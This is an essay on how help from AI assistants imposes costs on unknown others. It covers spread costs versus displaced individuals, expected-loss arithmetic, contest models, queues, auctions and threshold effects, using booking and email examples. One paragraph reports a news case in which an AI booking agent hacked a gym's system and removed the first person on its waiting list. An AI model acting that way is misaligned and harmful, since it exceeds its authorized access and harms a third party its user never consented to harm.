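# Statistical victims of AI assistance: when a cost that looks spread out falls on one unknown person

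## Costs shared by many and costs borne by one unknown person

Some of the help an AI assistant gives its user causes losses to people the user will never meet. The loss may be spread among many strangers, or it may fall entirely on one person whom nobody can identify. Economists and philosophers call such unidentifiable people statistical victims, and have argued about losses to them, mostly deaths, since the 1960s. The idea also fits smaller losses, such as missing out on a class, ticket or job.

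One user asks an assistant to email 10,000 strangers about a new product, and each of them needs three seconds to recognize and delete the email. Another user asks an agent (an assistant that acts for its user on websites or other systems) to book one of the last places in a yoga class that always sells out, using the studio's website. If the class has 20 places, 100 other people want one, and luck decides who gets them, the agent's booking lowers each of those people's chances from 20 in 100 to 19 in 100.

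Three seconds and one percentage point both look small enough for a crowd to absorb without noticing, and for the email this is correct. Deleting it takes 10,000 people a total of 30,000 seconds, or eight hours and twenty minutes, but each person loses only three seconds and nobody loses a working day. This is a spread cost, one that reaches many people and is still small for each of them after everything has happened.

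On the evening of the class, 19 of the hundred are in the room, 80 would have missed out anyway, and one is at home who would otherwise have been there. That person has lost a whole class. This is called displacement, which means that one person gets a place that someone else would have had. It happens because the places are in fixed supply, meaning that their number does not rise when more people try for them. If the studio opened a second session every time the first filled up, the user could have a place without anyone else losing one.

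An economist would measure both costs by expected loss, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. If a place is worth $30 to the person who misses it, each of the hundred people has an expected loss of 30 cents, for a total of $30. The total is right, but it leaves out how the $30 is distributed. Unlike the email's cost, the booking's is distributed differently depending on when one judges it. Judged ex ante, by each person's chances before anyone knows the outcome, the booking costs a hundred people 30 cents each. Judged ex post, by what each person ends up with, it costs one person $30 and the other 99 nothing.

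### From statistical lives to ordinary losses

The American economist Thomas Schelling distinguished an individual life from a statistical life in his 1968 essay "The Life You Save May Be Your Own". *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) opens with his illustration. A six-year-old girl needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas, and strangers swamp the post office with small change for her. But when people hear that, without a sales tax, the hospitals of Massachusetts will deteriorate and preventable deaths will rise by a barely perceptible amount, hardly anyone sends money.

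Schelling mainly wanted a way to value public programs that save lives, and he set individual lives aside to get one. His opening paragraph, quoted in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Hammitt and Treich, 2007), describes his subject as "not a particular death, but a statistical death". *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf, 2013) traces the problem back to the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the US Air Force. A 1950 RAND bombing study gave no weight to the lives of aircrews and recommended sending large numbers of cheap, vulnerable planes, which enraged the Air Force's commanders, many of them former pilots. RAND's economists then took up the question of what a crewman's life was worth in dollars, but did not settle it.

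Schelling asked instead what people would pay to make their own risk of death slightly smaller. In Banzhaf's example, cleaner air in a city of one million cuts each resident's risk of premature death by one in 500,000, or 0.0002 percentage points. The policy is expected to save two lives, but each resident gets only a small reduction in risk, and people put prices on small changes in risk all the time, for instance when they take a dangerous job for higher pay.

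In *The Rights of Statistical People*, the law professor Lisa Heinzerling (2000) distinguishes two meanings of "statistical life". The phrase can refer to a real life that is likely to be lost, though nobody can say whose, or only to a sum of many small risks. Heinzerling argues that where people die, more than a sum of risks is at stake. Analysts who price statistical lives also adjust the price for the years of life saved, so they treat what they are counting as lives.

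Her distinction applies to the yoga class and the email. The working day that the email uses up is only a total of small losses across many people, and no one person loses a day. But one person goes without the whole place in the yoga class.

The idea of a statistical victim also covers losses other than death. Jenni and Loewenstein applied it to jobs in the debate over the North American Free Trade Agreement, where opponents could point to particular people who would lose their jobs, while supporters could offer only the "statistical" jobs that would presumably follow. A statistical victim is a person who suffers a loss, or will suffer one, and cannot be identified by whoever causes it. A person can be identified without being named. Daniels (2012), in *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, counts the person lying injured in a wrecked car on a certain street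 corner as identified. The statistical victim is whoever, going by the traffic records, will be in a similar crash tomorrow.

### Three kinds of anonymity

There are different reasons why an assistant may be unable to identify the person who bears a cost. In *The normative significance of identifiability*, Żuradzki (2018) observes that philosophers and psychologists use "statistical" inconsistently to cover several of these reasons. He adds that he knows of no experiment that has tested whether people respond to the differences between them.

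Sometimes the loser is already a definite person and the assistant merely lacks the name. Suppose a place in a class comes free, and the assistant books it a second before the studio's software would have offered it to the first person on the waiting list. The assistant never sees the list, but a particular person is first on it. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, discusses a grimmer case of the same form, which the philosopher Michael Otsuka devised and called Dust. A government must either let a known man in Florida lose a leg or release a dust cloud over forty million Californians. The dust will kill exactly one of them, the one with a certain genetic predisposition. As far as anyone can tell, each Californian runs a risk of one in forty million. But the person with the predisposition would certainly die, and who that person is does not depend on what the government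 decides.

A similar case occurred in 2026. The Indian Express reported in *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system* that an agent working for an Australian man removed the person at the top of a gym's waiting list. Deleting a particular entry comes close to singling someone out, so the victim was anonymous mainly to the user and to readers of the news.

A lottery that nobody has drawn yet is different. Suppose the studio gives every applicant a random number on Friday and admits the 20 lowest, and the agent enters the user on Thursday. On Thursday, no particular person is going to lose a place to the user, but by Friday evening someone may have. If the user is among the 20, the applicant in 21st position would otherwise have been admitted, and anyone with the list can identify that person. Otsuka's parallel case, Wheel, replaces the dust with a giant roulette wheel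 in the sky that drops its ball, by real chance, on exactly one Californian. "The Californian whom the ball hits" refers to different people depending on how the wheel turns.

In some cases, nothing could ever settle who lost. If the studio draws numbered balls from a tumbling drum, one extra ball changes the collisions among all the others, so the draw would have gone differently without the user's ball, and inspecting the drum afterwards can't reveal who would have won. Pitcovski and Peet (2022), in *Counterfactuals, indeterminacy, and value*, give a reason to doubt that the question even has an answer. In their example, Ruth is driving to a junction where she plans to toss a coin. She will turn right on heads, very probably towards a treasure, and left on tails, very probably towards kidnappers. She dies before she gets there. A world in which she lives and tosses heads is just as close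 to the actual one as a world in which she lives and tosses tails, so neither "heads" nor "tails" is a true answer to how the coin would have landed. On their account, this holds even if the laws of nature leave nothing to chance.

Żuradzki's example is mass vaccination. Once everyone has been vaccinated, it is reasonable to think there is no fact about which people would have died without the vaccine. He reserves the term "statistical individual" for people in that position.

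In the drum case, 19 places went to other people instead of 20, but we can't identify anyone who lost a place as a result. The claim that one person lost a whole class is weakest here, because we can say only that the user's ball slightly reduced the chance of each applicant who went home without a place.

A case can change from one of these kinds to another over time. If the studio assigns its random numbers at noon and publishes them at six, there is no definite loser in the morning, but by three o'clock there is one, whom nobody has identified yet. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, gives the example of a loaded revolver whose cylinder someone has already spun. Whether pulling the trigger involves real chance or only ignorance depends on whether one considers the case from before the spin or after it.

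Whether a victim is identified can also depend on how much effort it takes to find out who they are. Żuradzki imagines a vaccine that fails in carriers of a rare gene. The carriers are definite people, but whether a health official can name them may depend on the price of a test. Hammitt and Treich treat being identified as a matter of degree, which depends on how much information there is about each person's risk. If an AI agent could open a waiting list in a second but doesn't, its ignorance of who is on the list may be partly a choice.

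### Anonymity and the things that come with it

In 1978 the economist and philosopher John Broome described a puzzle about how knowing who will die affects a decision. A project will kill one person in a group of similar people, such as the workers on a building site. While nobody knows who will die, the project may pass a cost-benefit test, because each worker would accept a modest payment for a small risk. Once everybody knows who it is, that worker might refuse any sum, and the project would fail the test even though the number of deaths is the same.

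Hammitt and Treich show how this can happen in a model with two people, which can be illustrated with simple figures. Each person has $100,000, which is of use only while they are alive. A project would pay each of them $40,000 and carries an average risk of death of one in four. If neither knows who is in danger, each would want about $33,000 to accept the risk, so the project passes. Now suppose both learn that one of them faces a risk of one in two and the other faces none. The endangered person wants $100,000 and the other wants nothing, so the average demand is $50,000 and the project fails. In both cases, the wealth the two can expect to live to enjoy averages $105,000 each, compared with $100,000 without the project. The average demand rises because money is worth less to someone who is less likely to live to spend it, so the compensation a person asks for grows faster than the risk.

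Missing a yoga class doesn't change how much money is worth to a person. Someone who would accept $30 for certainly losing their place would accept about 30 cents for a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing it. A hundred people facing that chance would therefore accept $30 in total, the same as one known loser. So for small losses, a change in the value of money is not a reason to treat known and unknown losers differently. Losing a job may be a harder case, because it can change how much a dollar is worth to a person.

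Known and unknown losers also differ in ways that are easy to mistake for anonymity because they often accompany it. Jenni and Loewenstein list four. People know more about an identified victim, and have often seen the victim's face and parents on television. The identified victim's loss is usually certain unless someone acts, while a statistical victim's is only probable. Identified victims also make up a large share of the group at risk, though this depends on how the group is defined, since 120 deaths in a plane crash can be counted against the millions who fly or the 120 people on board. Finally, people usually judge an identified victim's plight after the danger has struck (ex post) but weigh statistical risks in advance.

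A loss can be certain even when nobody knows who will bear it. Someone will be missing from the yoga class, though we can't say who. The loss falls on one person in a hundred if the group is all the applicants, or one in one if the group is only the person who misses out.

Philosophers disagree about whether anonymity matters in its own right. Otsuka argues in *Risking Life and Limb* that the case for preventing the greater harm holds under all three kinds of anonymity, whereas Steuwer would allow the risk in Wheel but not in Dust. An assistant making a booking has to decide whether a loss weighs less because nobody can say whose it is, or only when something else is also true, such as a low probability that anyone will lose at all or a cost that stays small for everyone who bears it.

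## How to work out who bears the cost

The total expected loss to strangers from a piece of help is the sum of *pᵢ* × *Lᵢ* over all of them, where *pᵢ* is the probability that stranger *i* loses an amount *Lᵢ*.

Two costs with the same total can fall on people quite differently, so one also has to know the most that any one person can lose. Charging each of 999 strangers 20 cents costs them about $200 in total. Giving each of them a one-in-5,000 risk of losing $1,000 costs them the same on average. But if at most one of them can lose the money, the risk leaves one person $1,000 poorer about one time in five and costs nobody anything the rest of the time.

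### Why the chances add up to the number of places

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 50 places and each has a 5% chance. Their chances add up to 1,000 × 0.05 = 50, which is also the number of places. This is always so when all the places fill. The sum of everyone's chances is the average number of people who get in, and here exactly 50 people get in every time. If there are *K* places and the applicants' chances are *q₁*, *q₂* and so on up to *q_N*, then

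*q₁* + *q₂* + … + *q_N* = *K*,

however unequal the chances are and however the organizer picks the winners. Whatever one applicant gains in probability, the others must lose in total.

If 1,000 people apply for 50 places and an assistant's help raises one applicant's chance from 5% to 25%, the other 999 can expect 49.75 places between them instead of 49.95. Together they lose a fifth of a place, and each one's chance falls on average by about 0.02 percentage points, from 5% to 4.98%.

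Nobody can lose a fifth of a place, though. Imagine running the selection 100 times. In about five of those runs the user would have got in without help, and in about 75 the user misses out even with it. In the remaining 20 the user gets in only because of the help, and somebody else goes without. So with probability 0.2 exactly one person loses a whole place, and with probability 0.8 nobody loses anything. (This assumes that the help never costs the user a place and doesn't reshuffle the other applicants. If it does reshuffle them, like an extra ball in a tumbling drum, the total is still a fifth of a place, but there may be no answer to the question of who lost it.)

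People have argued about this arithmetic in a real case. In the 1970s the medical school at the University of California, Davis, reserved 16 of its 100 seats each year for minority applicants. Allan Bakke, a rejected white applicant, sued, and in 1978 the US Supreme Court ordered the school to admit him. Liu (2002), in *The Causation Fallacy*, calculates that the 3,109 regular applicants of 1974 had an average chance of 2.7% of getting one of the 84 seats open to them, compared with 3.2% if all 100 had been open. He concludes that the quota was probably not why Bakke in particular missed out. *Affirmative Action Number Fun* (2003), a reply on the blog God of the Machine, objects that for every applicant who gets in because of the preference, another is rejected, and that it is "immaterial" which one.

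Both are right about the numbers. Half a percentage point across 3,109 people comes to 16 seats. Liu assumes that none of the 16 special admittees would have won a regular seat, so 16 is the most that regular applicants can have lost. The small average is good evidence against any one rejected applicant's claim to have lost a seat to the quota, but it is not evidence that few people lost one.

### When more people get the same help

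If 100 of the 1,000 applicants get the same help and each then has a 25% chance, together they can expect 25 places instead of five. The other 900 share the remaining 25, so their chance falls to about 2.8% each. Each of the 100 users could truthfully say that their own help lowered each rival's chance by only a few hundredths of a percentage point, but together their help took places from about 20 people on average.

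The advantage has to shrink as the help spreads, because 200 users with a 25% chance each would fill all 50 places. Once all 1,000 applicants have the help, each has a 5% chance again, and the time and money spent on it have been wasted unless it was useful for something besides winning a place.

*Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) models this kind of arms race among research assistants who hope to enter doctoral programs. A professor who uses AI to increase an assistant's visible output makes every other assistant look slightly worse, so the others adopt it too, and competition cancels the gains. Keiwan Wind, who studies information systems at McMaster University, expects something similar with online bookings. He told Isaacs (2026), in *The AI in the line*, that using an agent could go from an advantage to almost a requirement. He also said there is no good evidence yet of how many people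 book this way, so this is still a forecast.

### Effort as a share of everyone's effort

How fast does the advantage shrink? Economists study such situations with a contest success function, which *An Introduction to Contests* defines as a rule that turns the contestants' efforts into their chances of winning. The best-known one comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. In his 1980 model, as *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) presents it, a contestant's chance of winning is their own effort divided by everybody's effort:

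*qᵢ* = *eᵢ* / (*e₁* + *e₂* + … + *e_n*).

The competition works like a raffle in which each unit of effort earns a ticket. For the 1,000 applicants, there are 50 draws, leaving aside the small effect of nobody being able to win twice. To get from a 5% chance to 25%, one user needs about five tickets while everyone else has one. If 100 users have five tickets each, there are 1,400 tickets instead of 1,000. Each of those users then has a chance of about 18% instead of 25%, each of the other 900 applicants has about 3.6%, and about 13 places move from the others to the users instead of 20. If everyone has five tickets, there are 5,000 tickets and every chance is 5% again.

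The model can also be used to estimate the waste. Suppose *k* identical contestants compete for a single prize worth *R*. Each adds effort until another dollar's worth would raise their expected winnings by less than a dollar, which happens when each has spent *R*(*k* − 1)/*k*². *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives a formula for what each contestant has left over, which comes to *R*/*k*² in this case. If ten people compete for $1,000, each has a 10% chance of winning, worth $100, and spends $90 worth of effort on it. Together they spend $900, or 90% of the prize. With 1,000 contestants, the waste is 99.9% of the prize.

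In Tullock's model, an assistant that makes effort cheaper for everyone doesn't reduce this waste. If effort costs half as much, everyone puts in twice as much, and they spend the same $900.

But the near-total waste depends on the model's assumptions. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) models contests in which a fixed share of the entrants win, as with 50 places for 1,000 people, and each extra unit of effort is harder than the one before. In this model, contestants waste effort worth only a small part of the prizes' value when the prizes are small, but can waste effort worth more than the prizes when they are large. Some effort also isn't wasted, since a student who crams for an entrance exam may learn some chemistry.

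### The marginal loser under different rules

You can find the marginal loser by comparing the order in which the organizer would fill the places with and without the help. If there are 50 places, the marginal loser is the person who drops from 50th to 51st. Who that is depends on the rule for sharing out the places. Koh, Yang and Zhu (2006) mention lotteries for hunting permits and fishing berths, and waiting lines for medical care and subsidized housing.

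An assistant can help a user in a lottery by entering them when they would have forgotten, or by cheating and entering them several times. If the user is among the first 50 drawn, the marginal loser is the person drawn 51st, as in the yoga studio's lottery.

When places go to whoever books first, the marginal loser is the slowest of the people who would otherwise have got one, not a random person among them. Wind points out to Isaacs that first-come booking already favors people with fast internet and schedules flexible enough to be at a screen at the right moment. The person who would only just have got a place probably had fewer of these advantages than the other 49.

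An organizer can change who misses out without adding any places. In *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems*, Hakimov, Heller and colleagues (2019) propose that public offices collect applications for a period, such as a day, and then draw lots if there are too many. An AI agent that can book in a tenth of a second would beat almost everyone under a first-come rule, but in the lottery its user would have the same chance as anyone else who applied that day.

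If the organizer ranks applicants by merit, help affects other people's places only when it carries the user across the cut-off. Lifting a user from 120th to 90th costs nobody a place. Lifting the same user from 120th to 30th pushes out the applicant who was 50th. Applicants near the top or far below the line were never in danger, so the average loss of 0.02 percentage points describes hardly anyone. (The effect can be large enough to measure: Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, found that the choice of writing model alone displaced about 1.8 of 25 strong candidates in the worst pairing.)

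The person who bears the cost may also be someone other than the one who complains. When Davis rejected Bakke in 1974, he was not among the 20 people on its waiting list. According to Liu, another 12 applicants who were not on the list had higher ratings than his. If the school had opened the 16 reserved seats to everyone and followed its own order, it would have run out of seats before it reached him. The university replied that ratings did not wholly determine admission, and the same caution applies to rankings in general. Liu also argues that selective colleges weigh so many things that an extra seat doesn't simply go to the applicant with the next-best test score. The people who would have taken the extra seats are spread across the range of scores, and it may be impossible to identify them even with access to the application files.

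A waiting list passes the loss to someone lower in the ranking. Suppose the AI's help to a user pushes the applicant in 50th place onto the list, and six people then cancel. Without the help, the six places would have gone to the applicants ranked 51st to 56th. With it, they go to those ranked 50th to 55th, so the applicant the user displaced still gets in, a little later. The 56th applicant loses a place instead, and may never learn how close they were.

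Losses can also pass from one organization to another. Someone who misses a place at one college may take a place at another and displace a third person there. The chain ends when someone has nowhere else to go or finds a college with a spare place. Everyone who gets another place loses only the difference between that place and the one they missed.

### Queues that slow down and queues that close

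Some help makes other people lose time instead of places. In *Externalities in queues as stochastic processes*, Jacobovic and Mandjes (2022) study a queue with one server, such as a clerk at a counter, who takes people in order of arrival. They measure how much an extra customer delays everyone else as the total waiting time the others would save if that customer gave up.

Suppose the extra customer's business takes four minutes. Everyone who arrives behind them before the clerk would next have been free waits four minutes longer. After that, each minute the clerk would have been idle shortens the added wait by a minute, so it disappears once those idle minutes add up to four.

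For a queue that has settled into its long-run pattern, the average total is

*λx* / (2(1 − *ρ*)) × (*λμ₂* / (1 − *ρ*) + *x*),

where *x* is the length of the extra customer's business, *λ* is the number of arrivals per minute, *ρ* is the fraction of the time that the clerk is busy, and *μ₂* is the average of the squared service times. If someone arrives every five minutes on average and everyone's business takes exactly four, the clerk is busy 80% of the time. One extra visit then costs other people an average of 40 minutes in total, ten times the length of the visit. But none of them waits more than four extra minutes, so this is a spread cost even though the total is surprisingly large.

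Now suppose the clerk goes home at five o'clock, even if people are still in line. If the queue never empties that afternoon, the clerk has no idle time to absorb the extra four minutes. Everyone behind the user waits four minutes longer, and the person who would have reached the counter at 4:56 isn't served. The same visit now has both a spread cost, the longer waits, and a marginal loser, the person turned away. On a quiet afternoon, when the clerk would have had four idle minutes before closing, nobody loses their turn.

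The order of service also affects who has to wait longer. Che (2026), in *Dynamic Market Design*, lists it among the factors that determine how much a person burdens others by joining a queue. For instance, if the clerk serves the latest arrival first, a newcomer delays the people already in line, not those who come later.

### When places go to the highest bidder

Charging a price changes both who loses and how much they lose. Suppose the 50 places go to the 50 highest bidders, everyone bids what a place is worth to them, and each winner pays the highest losing bid. The 50th-highest bid is $102 and the 51st is $100, so each winner pays $100. Then an assistant finds the auction for a user who would have missed it, and bids $150. The person who bid $102 loses their place, and the price rises to $102.

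That person would have paid $100 for something worth $102 to them, so they lose the place but are only $2 worse off. The other 49 winners each pay $2 more than they would have. The rivals lose $100 between them, and the seller receives $100 more. Most of the cost is now a small price rise that the winners share, rather than one person's loss of a place. The auction also displaces the person who would have gained least from having a place.

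This is why economists treat buying differently from queueing. Che writes that in a competitive market, paying a price has no direct effect on others, whereas joining a queue can leave them significantly worse off. In the auction, the user pays $102, which is what the place was worth to the person who missed it. The seller also receives that money, while nobody gets back the time spent waiting in a queue.

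None of this applies when the price is fixed so low that more people want places than can get them. If the same places cost $10 each and are allocated by lottery, the marginal loser might be someone who would have paid $500. Scalpers' prices show roughly how far the official price can fall below what people will pay. Hakimov and colleagues report that people paid scalpers up to $500 for free appointments at German consulates, and that appointments at prestigious hospitals in China resold for up to 50 times their official price.

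Auctions have a weakness too, because people's bids depend on how much money they have. Someone who stops at $102 because they have no more money may lose something that matters to them far more than $2 does. Public offices often make appointments free so that access doesn't depend on income, and the auction's neat result is not an argument against that.

### When nobody loses a place

All applicants' chances add up to the number of places only if every place fills. If some may stay empty, the chances add up to the average number that fill. The number of places others lose, on average, then equals the user's gain in probability minus any increase in that average.

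If only 30 people want the 50 places, a user who becomes the 31st takes one that would have stayed empty, and the others lose nothing. Someone else loses only if the particular thing the user takes is scarce. A clinic may have free appointments all week but only one on Saturday morning. If the user takes that one, whoever misses it can come on Tuesday, and loses only whatever made Saturday better for them.

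Organizers sometimes add places because more people want them. An office that takes bookings first come, first served sees only that its appointments have run out. Hakimov and colleagues note that collecting applications first shows how many people want an appointment, so the office can add more if it has the staff. If an organizer adds only one place for every five extra applicants who would have got in, those five displace four people instead of five.

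Better matching can also fill places that would have stayed empty, as when an assistant points a job seeker to a vacancy that nobody suitable had noticed. It is less clear whether help with applications does this in practice. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) cites research in which algorithmic help with résumés increased hiring, but Pagan and colleagues cite an experiment in which giving AI to both sides of a job market produced more applications without making matching more efficient. Even when the number of jobs stays the same, help can put a better worker into one of them. The employer gains, but the person who would otherwise have had the job still loses it.

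Others can also lose more than anyone gains. Hakimov and colleagues write that every appointment at the German consulate in Beirut was taken, yet many of the people listed never came. Scalpers had reserved places under invented names and failed to sell them all. On a smaller scale, an assistant that books three restaurants so that its user can choose later also holds places that will go unused, unless it cancels two of the bookings in time for other people to take the tables.

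### Questions for sorting a case

1. Once everything has happened, what is the most that any one stranger can have lost? If it is a few seconds or a few cents, the cost is spread, however large the total.
2. Would the places have filled without the user? If not, and those left over are just as good, the user displaces nobody.
3. Does the supply grow when more people try for it? Subtract the extra places from the number that others lose.
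4. How much does the help change the user's chance? Someone who would have got in anyway takes nothing from anyone, while a rise from 5% to 25% moves a fifth of a place on average.
5. Who is the last person to get in under the organizer's rule, and what will they have instead if they miss out?
6. Does the price rise when the user competes? If so, some of the cost falls on rivals who still get a place, and the seller receives the money.
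7. How many other people are getting the same help? If it is a hundred, count the places that all of them move together. If it is nearly everyone, few places will have moved, and most of the cost will be wasted effort.

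## Spam, crowded queues and thresholds

Spam, or unsolicited bulk email, is a familiar example of a cost spread across many people. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that it cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year. Spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, so other people lost about $100 for every dollar that spam earned.

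The revenue figure draws on the work of computer scientists who infiltrated and monitored spammers' operations. People's time made up most of the cost, at just under $14 billion. The campaign blog Stop Junk Mail (2012) reconstructed that sum. Spammers were sending about 90 billion messages a day, and filters stopped all but 1.2% of them, which left people to delete about 394 billion a year by hand. At five seconds each, that took 547.5 million hours, so the total implies a value of about $25 an hour. The two economists called the 1.2% an educated guess. If the true share was half that, the cost in time was also half as large.

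In 2012 specialists sent most of this mail through networks of hijacked computers. An AI assistant lets an ordinary user send thousands of messages, each written for its recipient. Job applications, for example, have grown quickly. Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, cite a 45% rise in applications on LinkedIn within a year, reported in 2025 and widely attributed to generative AI. They studied Freelancer.com, which in April 2023 gave some of its members a tool that writes a cover letter with one click. Over the following months, freelancers used it for 16.8% of the letters they sent.

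The tool helps applicants write letters faster, but clients still need as long to read each one. The average job in that study drew about 51 applications. A client who spends 30 seconds on each needs 25 minutes to look through them, and a rise like LinkedIn's would add another 11 minutes.

### What a total of unnoticed seconds means

The user's product email takes a total of eight hours and twenty minutes from 10,000 strangers, which is worth about $208 at $25 an hour. If the email earns the user $50, the strangers' lost time is worth about four times the gain. If it earns $5,000, the gain is much larger than the loss. The total is useful for this comparison even when each person loses very little time.

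Stop Junk Mail objects to putting a price on a few seconds of each person's time, because hardly anyone would have earned or made anything in the three seconds it takes to delete an email. But someone who gets 50 such emails a day spends two and a half minutes deleting them, or about 15 hours a year. If the time spent on each deletion were worth nothing, those 15 hours would be worth nothing too.

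In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit discusses the same problem in road traffic. He imagines commuters who can go by car or by bus. When most of them drive, one more car saves its driver some time but delays a thousand others by two seconds each. These delays add up to about 33 minutes, which may be far more than the driver saves, even though most people would call a two-second delay trivial.

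If 1,001 commuters each delay the other thousand by two seconds, each of them loses about 33 minutes, which is also the total delay that each one causes the others. Similarly, if 10,001 people each sent all the others an email that took three seconds to delete, each of them would spend eight hours and twenty minutes deleting emails.

Parfit thought that people overlook such totals because their moral habits come from small communities, where a person could affect only a few neighbors and so couldn't do great harm without giving at least one of them a serious complaint. Someone who can reach thousands of people can do as much harm in total without giving anyone much to complain about.

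### Large losses inside small ones

Sometimes a harm that looks spread out includes a much larger loss to one person. Filters save people from deleting most spam by hand, but Rao told Wood (2012), in *The surprising economics of spam*, that a filter sometimes puts a legitimate message in the spam folder, and the recipient may miss a meeting as a result. An article from Knowledge at Wharton also describes overly sensitive filters blocking messages people want.

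Suppose a mail provider handles ten million legitimate messages a day and its filter wrongly discards one in 100,000 of them. Spam increases, so the provider tightens the filter, which now discards two in 100,000. The change saves a million people three seconds each, or 833 hours in all, but it also loses another 100 legitimate messages a day. Perhaps 99 of them are newsletters and receipts that nobody misses, and the other is an invitation to a job interview, so one person loses the chance of a job. That loss is invisible in an average over all the provider's customers, which makes the tighter filter look like a small gain for everyone.

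A slower office can do the same kind of damage. Suppose AI assistants help 600 people send long queries to a student finance office, and each query takes a clerk four minutes to answer. Answering them all takes 40 hours, a week of one clerk's work, and delays the 1,000 applications behind them by a day. The delay makes no difference to almost all the applicants, but one loses a university place because she needed a decision by Thursday and it arrives on Friday.

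Unlike the person turned away when a clerk goes home at five, the person harmed here could be anyone in the queue, because the university sets the deadline that makes the extra day matter. The office may not know about that deadline, and its records would show only that applications took a day longer than usual.

### When one more request tips the balance

The lost interview in the filter example is a threshold cost, meaning a loss that happens all at once when enough small contributions have added up. No single spam message made the provider tighten its filter. Anyone who sent one could say that the provider would almost certainly have tightened it anyway, which raises the question of whether sending that message did any harm.

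Parfit argued that a tiny chance of a very large effect can be worth taking seriously. He used an estimate that one vote in a large, closely fought state has about a one-in-100-million chance of deciding a US presidential election. The country then had about 200 million people. Multiplying the chance by the population gives two, so the expected benefit of a vote for the better candidate is twice the average benefit to each American of that candidate winning. On these figures, a vote does enough good to outweigh the burden of casting it if the average benefit is more than half that burden.

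Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, applied this reasoning to many everyday cases. In his main example, a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases have no effect on how many chickens farmers raise, but one in 25 triggers an order. A customer who doesn't know the day's sales has a 1/25 chance of causing farmers to raise 25 more chickens, so the expected effect is one chicken. The size of the crate doesn't matter, because a crate of 100 makes the chance a quarter as large and the effect four times as large. In every case the expected effect of one purchase equals the average effect of all of them.

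Whether a customer makes a difference depends on the day's total, and Kagan points out that it is not quite right to single out the 25th customer. If that customer had walked past, the next one would have been the 25th. If 67 people buy a chicken, the butcher orders two crates, and he would have ordered two if any one of them had stayed away. If exactly 50 people buy one, each of them made a difference, since 49 sales would have led to only one crate.

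The same argument applies to an office. Suppose a licensing office stops taking requests for a day after every 500th request, so that its staff can catch up, and restarts the count each month. On each closed day, 50 people miss a deadline and each pay a $100 late fee, so a closure costs the public $5,000. A user's agent is about to send the office one request.

If the monthly totals run into the thousands and follow no pattern, there is a 1-in-500 chance that the number of other requests will be one short of a multiple of 500. The user's request would then cause an extra $5,000 closure, so its expected cost is $5,000 / 500 = $10. The average cost is about the same, because a month with 10,000 requests has 20 closures, which cost $100,000, or $10 per request.

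Nobody actually loses $10, though. In 499 cases out of 500 the request causes no extra closure, and in the remaining case 50 people lose $100 each. (An extra request also makes the later closures come slightly sooner, which may change who is caught by them.)

### What slack changes

In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, Budolfson (2018) objects that people usually know more about the total than this argument assumes. He imagines a man named Richard who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month. Richard always sells between 14,000 and 16,000 of them, and a neighbor burns the rest in a stove. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month.

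So there is a threshold, and crossing it would add 5,000 shirts. But sales never come near 18,000, so the chance that exactly 18,001 people will buy a shirt this month is close to zero. The expected effect of buying one is therefore also close to zero, even though Richard prints more than one shirt for every one he sells. A buyer following Kagan's reasoning might instead assume a 1-in-5,000 chance of crossing the threshold and wrongly conclude that buying one shirt leads, on average, to one more being printed.

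The licensing office can have the same kind of slack. Suppose its monthly total averages 750 requests and is nearly always between 650 and 850. The office then closes once a month, after the 500th request, and almost never reaches the 1,000th. The closure costs $5,000, or about $6.67 per request. But an extra request adds a closure only if the other requests that month total exactly 499 or 999. If the monthly totals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50, the chance of this is about one in 17 million, so the expected cost of the extra request is about three hundredths of a cent.

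A bell curve probably makes very unusual months look rarer than they are. If in one month out of 1,000 something goes so wrong that any total is possible, the expected cost rises to about one cent, still far below $6.67.

Knowing more about the total can also make the expected cost of a request higher than the average cost. If the office usually gets between 460 and 540 requests, with an average of 500, the chance that one more request causes a closure is about 1 in 50. The expected cost of that request is then $100, roughly 20 times the average cost.

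| What the user knows about the month's total | Chance that one more request causes a closure | Expected cost of the request | Average cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is in the thousands and follows no pattern | 1 in 500 | $10 | about $10 |
| It averages 750, nearly always 650 to 850 | about 1 in 17 million | 0.03 cents | $6.67 |
| It averages 500, nearly always 460 to 540 | about 1 in 50 | about $100 | about $5 |

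Budolfson argues that real supply chains are full of slack, and that whether the slack is reliable matters more than how much there is. Supermarkets sell some of their out-of-date meat to dog food plants, for example, so buying one fewer steak may only mean slightly more dog food. Ranchers who lease grazing land from the US government tend to raise as many cattle as their permits allow, regardless of the price of beef. His electricity example fits less well, because a grid stores little energy. Generators have to supply almost exactly what people use, even if nobody at the power station could detect one household turning off its lights.

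Slack may not last, either. Kagan notes that a butcher doesn't want unsold chickens to pile up and rot, so his orders have to follow his sales. Few businesses have a neighbor who will cook what they don't sell. If the licensing office finds it could handle another 200 requests a month, it may move a clerk elsewhere, and the next closure will then come sooner. One request may have almost no expected effect this month, but steady demand over several years helps determine how many clerks the office employs.

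An AI agent that sends one query to a large website with plenty of spare capacity, or to an office on a quiet day, is close to the T-shirt case. At a consulate whose appointments always run out, every appointment the agent books is one that somebody else could have had. A shop that restocks by the crate is close to Kagan's case, at least for a customer who can't see how many crates are left. The agent may be able to find out which situation it is in. For example, if the licensing office publishes a running count and 740 requests have come in by the last afternoon of the month, the agent can be almost sure that one more won't cause a closure.

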